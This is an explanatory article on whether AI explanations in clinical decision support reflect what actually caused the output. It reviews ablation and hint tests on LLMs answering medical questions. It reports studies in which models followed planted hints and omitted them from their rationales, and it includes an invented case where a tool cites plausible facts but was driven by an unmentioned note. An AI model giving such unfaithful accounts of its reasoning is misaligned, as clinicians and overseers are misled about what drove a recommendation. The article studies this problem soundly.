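# Regulating AI Explanations in Clinical Decision Support When the Stated Reason May Not Be the Cause

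## What is an AI explanation in clinical software, and what would make it causal?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It predates modern AI. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists forms of CDS including computerized alerts, order sets for particular conditions, patient data summaries and diagnostic support. Some tools only fetch information. Others use a statistical or AI model to estimate a risk, flag a finding on a scan or recommend a drug. These increasingly display a reason beside the result to give the clinician something to check before acting.

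People in the field call that displayed reason an explanation, which suggests an account of why the software produced the result. Often the display is something looser, and how much looser depends on what it contains and how the software makes it.

### What the software displays

A feature score is a number stating how much one input, such as age or a laboratory value, contributed to an output. Some models calculate their output directly from these scores. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Each term in the model gives the patient a risk score. The software adds the scores to a baseline and converts the total, s, into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a total of 0 means a 50% risk and a total of about −2.2 means roughly 10%. For one high-risk patient, the largest contributions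 came from frequent recent admissions and large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug.

Most modern models contain no such sum, so developers estimate the scores from outside the model, commonly with SHAP or LIME. These methods can point to the inputs that most influenced a prediction, but *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) notes that they do not reveal the associations the model has learned. Heat maps do a similar job for images, using a coloured overlay to show which parts of a scan are said to have influenced the output.

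Large language models (LLMs) are AI models trained on text that write their answers in ordinary language. They can also write reasons for those answers. A rationale is the written reasons a system displays for a recommendation. Many LLMs also produce a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. Users often see only a summary of this text, and summarizing can introduce another mismatch between the stated reasons and what produced the answer.

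Finally, a tool may cite a guideline or a paper. Some systems write the answer first and then search for supporting documents. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) classes those citations as unfaithful by design, because a document found after the answer was written cannot have influenced it. Other systems retrieve documents first and write with them in view, so the documents can influence the answer but may not. Citations also tend to point to a whole paper or guideline section, as *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) notes, so the reader has to find the relevant line. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), models that had identified a guideline's recommendation gave the guideline's correct title only 3.6% to 29.7% of the time.

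### An invented case: drug A

Suppose a patient arrives in hospital with pneumonia, and a CDS tool built on an LLM reads the record and recommends drug A. Its rationale cites a recent hospital stay and an earlier course of antibiotics. Both facts are in the record, and both are legitimate reasons for choosing an antibiotic. The FDA guidance includes a similar product among its examples, software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospitalizations and previous antibiotic exposure.

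The record also contains a colleague's note, "started on drug A", which does not appear in the rationale. A tester runs the tool on edited copies of the record.

| Record given to the tool | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Complete | Drug A |
| Hospital stay and earlier antibiotics deleted | Drug A |
| Colleague's note deleted, both cited facts kept | A different drug |

The tool recommended drug A with or without the two cited facts as long as the note was present, and the two facts were not enough to produce that recommendation once the note was removed. So the note drove the recommendation. Using the note is not necessarily a mistake, since it can be sensible to continue a treatment already under way. But the clinician reads a rationale about hospital stays and antibiotics and has no way of knowing that the recommendation depended on the note.

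### Three claims that look alike on a screen

A reader could take the tool's rationale in any of three ways.

The most natural reading is that the tool recommended drug A because of the hospital stay and the antibiotics. That is a claim about how the software behaved in this one case, and it is false.

The same sentence can also mean "this evidence supports the recommendation", which is a claim about medicine and may well be true of drug A. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of research on explanations, lists "justification" as a popular type of explanation, one that gives insight into why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the algorithm works. A justification can therefore be sound even if it is unrelated to how the software reached its recommendation.

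The text may instead be a general claim about how the system works. A product description stating that the tool considers the whole record, including free-text notes, would be accurate here but of little help at the bedside, because it would not show that a note determined this patient's recommendation. General claims can be much more informative. Caruana and colleagues could plot their pneumonia model's risk score against age, and the curve is flat until about 50 and climbs steeply from the late sixties. But even a good general description does not show which factor mattered most for a particular patient.

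A clinician can judge whether the evidence supports the recommendation by reading the record and applying medical knowledge. But finding out what caused the software's output requires an experiment on the software, which a clinician will not run during a shift.

Wallat and colleagues use a simple example to show that a correct citation may not be the source of the answer. Someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the system answers Berlin and cites a document that says so. The model may have generated the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed. The user can't tell from the screen whether this happened or the answer came from the document.

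### The cause of the output and the cause of the illness

"Cause" has a second meaning in a hospital, which can create a separate confusion. A clinician who asks why usually wants to know what made the patient ill or what will make the patient better. Medicine has its own standards for such claims. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) credits the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner with distinguishing statistical correlations, which only describe regularities, from probabilistic causal claims, which can guide treatment.

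A feature score can perfectly identify what caused a model's output without showing what caused anything in the patient. In the readmission model, large doses of an antibiotic raise the predicted risk. The more likely cause of readmission is an infection that is not responding to treatment, rather than the antibiotic itself, but Caruana and colleagues leave that inference to the medical expert. They write that their models accurately explain the predictions they make but are still based on correlation.

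### Faithful and plausible

The standard vocabulary comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). A faithful explanation correctly reports what drove the system's output. A plausible explanation is one that people, here clinicians, find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The drug A rationale is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case when someone makes a consequential decision believing the explanation is faithful. Their example is a judge reading a prediction of reoffending.

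Neither property has much to do with whether the answer is right. Afolabi and colleagues gave three commercial LLMs 100 medical licensing questions, then repeated the questions with an added line naming the correct option. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 92% to 100% and Gemini's from 89% to 99%, and the explanations from these two models almost never mentioned the hint. For questions the models could already answer, the omission proves little, because the hint may have made no difference. The few questions they answered correctly only with the hint are stronger evidence, because the explanations for those correct answers left out what produced them.

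A model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason can fail on other cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) compares such a model to a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student does well in exams but can get a case wrong when the diagnosis depends on a subtle finding in the heart tracing.

In the reverse case, a model gives a faithful reason for a wrong answer. A well-known medical example comes from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. A model built from readable rules learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. This pattern was real in the data because asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often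 than other patients. But the rule was dangerous as advice on whom to send home, because asthmatics who do not get that care are at much higher risk. The rule accurately described how the model reached its prediction, and people caught the problem because they could read the rule. The team concluded that its more accurate neural network had surely learned the same pattern. The network might also have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see, so the team did not use it on patients. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern again in their own readable model and could correct it by removing or redrawing a single term.

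A faithful explanation of a bad recommendation gives the clinician a chance to see what is wrong with it, which seems to be the best argument for caring about faithfulness.

Clinicians cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful to the model's actual process. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. Asking doctors to rate rationales therefore measures plausibility. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) accepts this limit for its own scoring scheme. It scores what it calls "expressed clinical reasoning" and states that a high score is not evidence of the model's internal process. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right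 and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though every explanation would be false.

They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read omits some of what the model did, so someone can always find a case where the explanation doesn't match the model's behavior. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

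### What would make an explanation causal

The tester's edits to the drug A record follow the usual method of changing one fact, holding the rest of the case fixed, and checking whether the output changes. If it does, that fact had a causal effect on the output. Researchers call this an ablation test when the change removes a cited fact or reasoning step. A hint test instead adds a cue that sways the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it.

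Bolla and colleagues use ablation to calculate a score, the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the model's answer. In their example, the model cited five concepts for a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate. Removing the heart defect changed the answer but removing the facial abnormalities did not, and the final score was three out of five. Two of the three concepts counted as causal were diagnoses that don't appear in the paper's summary of the patient's history, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

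A score of this kind covers only what the explanation cites. It would correctly give the drug A rationale zero out of two, but it would miss the colleague's note. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) account for both cited facts that had no effect and omitted facts that did. They list the concepts in a case, whether or not the explanation mentions them, and estimate two numbers for each. The first is the concept's causal effect, measured by how much the distribution of the model's answers over repeated runs shifts when only that concept changes. The second is how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts, from 1 for a perfect positive relationship to −1 for a perfect negative one. For drug A, the correlation would be −1 if we included only the two cited facts, which had no effect, and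 the omitted note, which was decisive.

One of their real cases shows the same pattern. A 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice, and the question is which long-term treatment is best. The concept with the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer was her mental status on arrival (0.32), which its explanations never mentioned. They almost always mentioned her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of further treatment (0.10). The correlation for the case was −0.27, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22, so the overall score is uncertain even though the omission is clear.

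Deletion tests can also mislead. If two facts are each enough to produce the model's answer, removing them one at a time changes nothing, and both appear to have no effect. Afolabi and colleagues therefore treat their single-step deletions as a lower bound on causal influence. The drug A tester avoided this problem by deleting both facts together. An edited record may also read oddly, and the model may be responding to that. These are reasons to repeat a test, vary the edits, and interpret a single unchanged answer cautiously.

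### Why it matters when deciding whether to override

The clinician looking at drug A can go wrong by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice (over-reliance). Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily, or to miss what it does not flag. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* reports that the FDA's 2022 guidance considered this bias more likely when software offers one answer instead of a list. The 2026 version still warns about it, especially where time is short, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

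Automation bias is a disposition in people. Over-reliance is an outcome that researchers can count, and an unfaithful rationale can produce it even in someone with no automation bias. Suppose the colleague chose drug A by mistake, having missed an allergy. A careful clinician checks the rationale against the record, finds the hospital stay and the antibiotics, and sees that both are relevant. The clinician goes ahead, reassured because the colleague and the software seem to have chosen the same drug independently, when in fact the software only repeated the colleague's choice. A faithful rationale ("a colleague has already started this drug") would have prompted the clinician to phone the colleague.

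The rationale also misleads the clinician about what should change their mind. If the hospital stay turns out to be from another patient's record, the clinician will expect the case for drug A to weaken and may wait for the tool to revise its advice, but the tool will keep recommending drug A.

A serious objection is that doctors are not so different. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) draws on psychological work suggesting that experts often give plausible accounts of decisions whose real causes they cannot access. It concludes that what matters is whether someone can verify the output, whatever the reasoning behind it. That seems right when the clinician can fully verify a recommendation from the record, but a clinician with the time and knowledge to do that has little need for the tool's opinion. The advice has the most influence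 when the clinician is unsure, and then it matters a great deal whether the tool weighed the patient's history or copied a line from the notes.

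## How often do written rationales fail to reflect what drove the answer?

The published measurements do not yield a single failure rate, and most come from LLMs answering medical exam questions rather than from products that hospitals use. The best-supported finding is that models often follow a planted hint without mentioning it in the rationale. Estimates of how many cited facts affected the answer are much less reliable, because the usual method has two flaws that bias the estimates in opposite directions.

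Clinical research on this question is also scarce. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews the tools for scoring clinical reasoning and concludes that faithfulness is the weakest area. It identifies one clinical ablation study, which used multiple-choice questions.

### Deleting what the rationale cites

An ablation test, like the one on drug A, deletes an item the rationale cites and checks whether the answer changes. Repeating this for every cited item gives the share whose removal alone changes the answer.

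Deleting a step from a model's rationale and making the model answer from what is left tests whether the written text feeds into the answer, while deleting a fact from the question tests whether the answer depends on that fact. Afolabi and colleagues edited the question, although they describe their experiment as removing reasoning steps. Each model had to give up to five steps and support each with a short quotation copied from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" in the question and asked again. Their results therefore show whether the answers depended on the cited facts, but not whether the model used its written steps to reach them.

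One study tested three 2025 models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. Blanking out one quoted passage at a time changed the answer about 10% of the time for ChatGPT, 12% for Claude and 11% for Gemini, so roughly nine in ten of the passages could be removed individually without affecting the answer.

Afolabi and colleagues also found that deletions corrected wrong answers more often than they spoiled right ones (31% against 5% for ChatGPT), which they take as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. This evidence seems weak. ChatGPT initially got 92 of the 100 questions right, so the 31% comes from eight questions. A model is also likely to have low confidence in its wrong answers, so it may change them regardless of what the researcher deletes. For Claude and Gemini, the confidence interval for the difference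 includes zero.

The researchers' own sample question shows another problem. It describes a six-month-old boy with silver hair, light skin and repeated infections, which point to a rare immune disorder. The model cited "recurrent bacterial infections", and the researchers blanked out those words. But the next sentence still mentioned his several hospital stays for bacterial infections. The model still had most of the information, so an unchanged answer is no evidence that the infections were irrelevant.

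Bolla and colleagues ran a larger version with 150 MedQA questions and six models, including GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma, a Google model trained further on medical text. Their Causal Faithfulness Score for a question q and a model m is

CFS(q, m) = |{c ∈ C : A(q∖c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

where C is the set of concepts the model cites, A(q) is its answer to the full question, and A(q∖c) is its answer once the researchers have deleted concept c. The vertical bars mean "the number of". In the case of the newborn with a heart defect, which scored 0.60, deleting the defect made GPT-4o-mini switch from a low hormone level to a sign of bowel obstruction. Deleting the mother's substance use made no difference.

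Bolla and colleagues report that only 23.3% of cited concepts were causally necessary, although their own tables average about 25%. Correct answers scored lower than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398), which they call the correctness paradox. Answers that stayed the same across repeated runs also scored lower than answers that varied, with a rank correlation of −0.466 between consistency and the score. Their explanation is that a model can reach the right answer by a reliable shortcut and then write a justification in fluent clinical language.

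The test does not support the conclusion that about three quarters of the rationale a clinician reads plays no part in producing the answer, or that this problem is worst when the answer is right. I expect many readers to draw that conclusion because it is what the result suggests at face value.

### When any two of three findings are enough

Doctors usually diagnose acute pancreatitis when a patient has at least two of three findings: typical abdominal pain, a large rise in a pancreatic enzyme in the blood, and characteristic changes on a scan. Suppose a model follows exactly this rule, and a patient has all three findings. Its rationale cites all three.

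| Findings left in the record | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| All three | Pancreatitis |
| Any two | Pancreatitis |
| Any one | Something else |
| None | Something else |

Deleting any one finding leaves two, so the answer never changes and the score is 0 out of 3. An ablation test would class this rationale as completely unfaithful, even though it accurately describes what the model did. Each finding contributes because it can change the answer when exactly one of the others is present.

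Exam questions are especially prone to this because they often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. This redundancy could also produce the correctness paradox without the model taking any shortcut. When the evidence is overwhelming, the model can easily get the right answer and will give it every time, and deleting any one clue won't change that answer. Bolla and colleagues did find lower scores on easier questions, and they list redundant cues among their study's limitations.

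The redundancy can be inside the model as well as in the patient's record. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model explaining that the square root of 144 is 12. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning, it still answered 12. The model may have memorized the fact and also be able to work it out, in which case it can still answer when one of the two methods is blocked.

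Researchers can account for redundancy in the record by deleting cited facts in combination. Five cited facts have 31 possible combinations, which is feasible for a test set but requires many more model runs. Deleting everything the rationale cites at once requires fewer. *SAE-Audit* (2026) did this with 250 clinical-trial protocols, asking LLMs to predict whether each trial would be completed and to quote up to five pieces of evidence. One of the models, deepseek-v4-flash, gave exactly the same probability for 37% of the protocols after all its cited evidence was deleted.

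That result is harder to explain away than those from single deletions, because when all the cited passages are missing, none can substitute for another. Uncited passages could still substitute for them, since a long protocol may state the same thing in several places. In the same study, between 16% and 19% of the quotations the LLMs gave as evidence could not be found in the protocol. A regulator or a hospital could check for that without working out what caused the answer.

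### How often the answer changes when nothing has changed

Redundancy makes ablation scores too low, but chance can make them too high because an LLM can give different answers to the same question. Developers control how much its output varies with a setting called temperature, and above zero the model sometimes picks a less likely word. Some answers that change after a deletion would therefore have changed anyway, but they still raise the score.

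Afolabi and colleagues report no control run on unaltered questions. Bolla and colleagues asked each unaltered question ten times, at a temperature of 0.7, and report how consistent the answers were. They did not subtract this variation from their scores, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

Let a be the share of runs that give the most common answer, and pᵢ the share that give answer i. Two separate runs agree with probability Σpᵢ². This sum is at least a², because the most common answer alone contributes that much, and at most a, because no pᵢ is larger than a. Two runs therefore differ with probability between 1 − a and 1 − a², and 1 − a² is at most 2(1 − a). A model with 92% consistency (a = 0.92) should change its answer on between 8% and 16% of repeats.

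As another comparison, Bolla and colleagues had each question reworded three times, with instructions to keep every clinical detail, and counted how often the answer stayed the same.

| Model | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Estimated change on an unaltered repeat | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33% | 8–16% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17–34% | 30% |
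| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 27–54% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8–16% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 4–8% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9–18% | 14% |

Averaged over the six models, deletions changed 25% of answers, while repeating the questions unaltered would change roughly 12% to 24%, a difference of 1 to 13 percentage points. The same subtraction leaves almost nothing of the scores for OpenBioLLM and MiniMax, but at least half for DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. OpenBioLLM's answers changed far more often when the researchers reworded a question than when they removed something its rationale cited as a basis for the answer.

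This estimate assumes that the deletion runs used the same temperature as the repeats, which the paper does not state. At a temperature of zero, repeats would nearly always agree, so there would be much less to subtract. Even then, the rewording figures call for caution, because they show that wording changes that should not matter can easily change an answer. In the newborn case, one of the three rewordings changed the diagnosis.

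Chance could also account for the gap between right and wrong answers. Models tend to be less consistent on questions they get wrong, so a wrong answer is more likely to change on any second run. Bolla and colleagues do not give separate repeat rates for right and wrong answers, but their averages are consistent with this explanation. About 80% of the answers were right. If right answers changed on 8% of repeats and wrong ones on 27%, the overall rate would be about 12%, the bottom of the estimated range. Subtracting each group's repeat rate would then leave a score of about 13% in both groups, which would resolve the paradox.

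The link with consistency is partly built into the test. If deletions had no effect, only answers that already varied between runs would change, so the score would fall as consistency rose. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole link. Deletions changed MedGemma's answer 90% of the time on the questions where it was least consistent, whereas two random runs on a question with five options can differ at most 80% of the time on average. However, given MedGemma's high overall consistency, that group can contain fewer than 20 questions.

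The most informative figure may come from the cases where MiniMax gave the same answer in all ten runs. Chance should contribute very little there, and deleting a cited concept changed the answer only about 4% of the time. The cause of that low rate could be a shortcut, as Bolla and colleagues think, or redundancy, but deleting one concept at a time cannot distinguish between them.

A better experiment would repeat the unaltered question as often as the edited one and also delete random passages of similar length for comparison. *SAE-Audit* includes a random-deletion comparison for its proposed method, a probe separate from the LLMs' rationales. Deleting the passages the probe cited moved its prediction 2.6 times as much as deleting random ones, and a ratio like this is much more informative than a raw count of changed answers.

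### Measuring shifts in the answer over many runs

Matton and colleagues handle chance by putting each version of a question to the model 50 times and comparing the whole spread of answers. If P(y) is the share of runs that give answer y to the original question, and P′(y) is the share after the researchers remove one concept, they measure the concept's effect as

D(P′‖P) = Σ P′(y) ln[P′(y)/P(y)]

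This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two spreads are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model picks one option in 95% of runs and another in the remaining 5%. If removing a concept changes the split to 70% and 30%, the effect is 0.32, the same as that of mental status in the anorexia case, the fact that Claude's explanations never mentioned. Comparing one run before the removal with one run after it would miss a shift of this size about two times in three.

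The method also pools information across related concepts, so a few odd runs on one question do not dominate the results. On 30 MedQA questions, the correlation between a fact's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanations was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These positive correlations mean that facts mentioned in explanations tend to matter more than facts left out. But the relationship is loose and the estimates are imprecise, with Claude's interval running from 0.01 to 0.59.

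The oldest of the three models scored best, which looks like the correctness paradox again. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found the same ordering with the same metric, using 20 MedQA questions and 25 runs of each version. GPT-4.1-mini answered 92% of questions correctly and scored 0.17 for faithfulness, while the smallest model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, answered 44% correctly and scored 0.29. The repeated runs make chance changes a less likely explanation here than in Bolla and colleagues' data. But the intervals mostly overlap (−0.11 to 0.47 and −0.01 to 0.59), so the ordering could easily differ in another sample of questions.

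In one variation, they had the model answer first and explain afterwards, as happens when a user asks why. This is closer to how people use clinical software. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell to 0.06, and the small Llama's rose to 0.42. With only 20 questions, neither change is reliable, but a developer should not assume that a faithfulness score measured with one prompt applies to another.

Repeated runs do not solve the redundancy problem. Matton and colleagues change one concept at a time, so their method would also fail on the pancreatitis rule. They acknowledge that it can fail when concepts are correlated, and they suggest changing several concepts together in future work.

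### Adding a hint

In a hint test, the researcher adds a cue pointing to a wrong option and, if the answer switches to that option, checks whether the rationale mentions the cue. A random change is less likely to be mistaken for the cue's effect, because it would have to land on the one option the researcher chose. Redundancy also matters less, because the test adds a cause instead of trying to remove one.

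Afolabi and colleagues also tried hints that named a wrong option, in the form "Hint: the correct answer is B". ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. In nearly all of these cases, the model had switched from a different answer (72%, 77% and 82% of questions, respectively). ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%. These effects are far larger than the repeat rates above could produce.

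ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations omitted the incorrect hints, as they had the correct ones. Claude's explanations mentioned the incorrect hints in 51% of cases, but Claude chose the wrong option about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint. Disclosure could still help clinicians, because if they see that a recommendation rests on someone's suggestion, they can check that suggestion.

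The 51% and near-zero figures are probably too low. The models had only two to four sentences to explain their reasoning, and the researchers detected acknowledgement by searching for phrases containing the word "hint". That search would have missed an explanation that referred to "the answer provided". Afolabi and colleagues also concede that it may be unsurprising for a model trained to follow instructions to go along with such a blunt hint. The model's failure to mention the hint is more worrying, since nothing in the task required the model to hide where the answer came from.

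Subtler cues may work differently from explicit hints. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples whose correct option was always in the same position. The models picked up the pattern and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, using three worked examples whose answer was always B. Those models wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of questions. The weakness for position patterns seems to have faded, at least on questions these models find easy, but the weakness for explicit hints has not.

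*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) ran the hint test on a much larger scale, with 1,804 medical questions, seven kinds of hint and seven models. Some hints resemble things that could turn up in real use, such as a suggestion from the user, a reference to a clinical guideline or a reminder of the model's own earlier answer. Each question appeared once without a hint and twice with each kind of hint, which pointed to a different option each time. This made 15 versions of each question and about 189,000 responses in all.

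The paper's printed formula for faithfulness counts the responses that switched to the hinted option and acknowledged the hint, as a share of all responses. A score calculated this way could not exceed the share of responses that switched. Yet the reported scores reach 84% for QwQ-32B, a model that resisted hints better than average. The published scores therefore appear to be shares of the switched answers only, which is the more useful measure.

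On that reading, GPT-4o acknowledged the hint in 20% to 30% of the cases where it followed one. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint. Across models, it averaged below 10% for hints hidden in structured data and for reminders of an earlier answer, although the reminders seldom changed the final answer. Ji and colleagues used another LLM to judge whether each response acknowledged the hint, and people checked a subset of its judgements.

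The paper concludes that accuracy and safety trade off against each other, citing a correlation of −0.53. With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The wide spread between models is better supported, and it suggests that failing to mention hints is not inevitable for LLMs.

The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which part of the output researchers check. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested several families of reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out long working before they answer, and found that they acknowledged hints more often in this working than in the text meant for the user. A CDS product that displays only the final text could therefore omit an influence that its developer would have found in the full record.

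### Can a rationale be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Researchers disagree about what it proves when a written rationale omits a hint. Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an adequate explanation unless someone has checked it against the model's behaviour. They want each step to affect the answer, the answer to depend on the stated reasoning rather than an unstated cause, and the text to disclose every critical cause. They also look for sound reasoning, but accept that a faithful account of a bad argument will be unsound.

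Many researchers appear not to check whether a chain of thought reflects the model's real computation. Among 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 217 built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that it does. The share was higher in medical AI, at 14 of 35 papers, but that sample is small.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to an earlier version of that argument, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. An LLM's computation is spread over many parallel components, so a rationale could report real reasoning accurately and still omit the hint.

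In their own hint tests on three small models, using general-knowledge questions, they classed at least 80% of rationales as unfaithful. In one of their other tests on those rationales, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. So some rationales that never mention the hint still help to produce the answer.

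They also measured how likely at least one rationale is to mention the hint if the model gets k attempts. With n sampled rationales whose answers follow the hint, of which c mention it, the formula for each question is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model went close to 0.9 with 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava see the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning reflects the hint throughout and only sometimes puts it into words.

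This part of the reply is not very convincing. The score can never fall as the number of attempts, k, grows, whatever the model is doing. If each rationale independently had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would give 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The reply's better evidence is that extra attempts barely helped with two other kinds of hint, but a near-zero chance on each attempt would produce the same result. And a clinician normally sees only one rationale, so the single-attempt score is the one that matters at the bedside.

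Their strongest argument comes from an experiment that separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. They let the model write one rationale without the hint (c) and another with it (c_h), keeping only rationales that do not mention the hint. They then mix and match the questions and rationales and record p_h, the probability of the hinted answer:

- Direct effect = average of p_h(question with hint, c) − p_h(question without hint, c)
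- Indirect effect = average of p_h(question without hint, c_h) − p_h(question without hint, c)

The indirect effect measures how the answer changes when the hint is removed but the reasoning written under its influence is kept. For the professor hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and in some cases it was larger than the direct effect. The hint changed the reasoning, which in turn changed the answer, and this counts against the idea that these rationales are always made up after the decision.

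Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their automated judge of whether a rationale mentioned the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the rationales it flagged mentioned the hint, and it caught only 31% of those that did. Other studies that use an LLM as the judge may have similar errors. The study's conclusions held when Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests that replace or unlearn reasoning on rationales containing none of the hint's words. Checks on two larger models gave broadly similar results, but none of the questions were clinical.

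Barez and colleagues now cite this reply and accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they maintain that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues allow a rationale to omit some internal computations, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all rationales are faithful. Both papers recommend using several kinds of test together.

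The dispute over the word matters less to a clinician than what the rationale leaves out. Suppose the colleague's note led the model to write a paragraph about hospital stays and antibiotics, and that paragraph then led it to recommend drug A. Zaman and Srivastava's experiment would correctly find that the rationale helped to cause the recommendation. But the clinician reading it would still not know about the note, and so would have no reason to phone the colleague.

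## Are heat maps and feature scores more reliable than written rationales?

Heat maps and feature scores are easier to reproduce and test than written rationales because software computes them from the model with a fixed formula, whereas an LLM writes its rationale as more text. But that doesn't make them faithful to how the model reached its output. Two well-regarded formulas can rank the same patient's features in opposite orders, and some heat maps hardly depend on what the model has learned. In a large 2026 study of chest X-rays, the heat maps for false alarms usually looked as sensible as those for correct findings.

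### How software draws a heat map

The simplest heat map shows the gradient, which is how much the model's score for a finding would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a widely used alternative, works on a late stage of the network. By then the network has reduced the scan to a stack of small grids, each recording where some learned pattern appears. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network with 1,024 of these grids, each 10 × 10 cells.

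Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight, which is the average effect of a small increase in its cells on the score y:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value in row i and column j of grid k, and Z is the number of cells. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted grids and sets any negative total to zero:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

Suppose there are only two grids, with weights 2 and −1. A cell with the values 3 and 1 gets a heat of 5. A cell with the values 1 and 4 gets −2, which becomes 0. The software stretches the result over the scan and colours it.

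Setting negative totals to zero removes the areas that counted against the finding. The map is also coarse, since each cell in this network covers 32 × 32 pixels. The most serious limitation is that a heat map shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If a model flags a collapsed lung and the map highlights the upper chest, the model may have detected the edge of the lung or the drain that a doctor inserted to treat the collapse.

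For networks of this type, Chapagai and colleagues point out that the values in the heat map, before the negative ones are set to zero, add up to the score itself, apart from two constants. So a bright map beside a high score is the same evidence spread over an image, though it can look like a second piece of evidence.

### A Shapley score in numbers

SHAP, the usual source of feature scores, adapts a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among the players of a game. In SHAP, the players are the patient's features, and the payoff is the gap between the patient's predicted risk and the average.

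Suppose a model predicts the risk of death from age and lactate, a blood test that rises when tissues lack oxygen.

| Features given to the model | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Age | 14% |
| Lactate | 20% |
| Both | 30% |

Age adds 4 percentage points if it comes first and 10 if it comes after lactate, so its score is the average, 7. Lactate adds 10 if it comes first and 16 if it comes after age, so its score is 13. The two scores sum to 20, which is the gap between this patient and the average. With more features, the calculation averages over every possible order. Twenty features have over a million combinations, so the software usually estimates the scores.

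This averaging handles redundancy better than deleting one item at a time. Under the pancreatitis rule, each of the three findings completes the diagnosis in two of the six possible orders, so each scores one third instead of zero. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives a real example of the two methods ranking one patient's features differently. The input was a description of an acute stroke. Removing any single word changed the model's output by less than 0.01, and the resulting ranking placed filler words highly. Shapley-type methods ranked the three main signs of stroke first.

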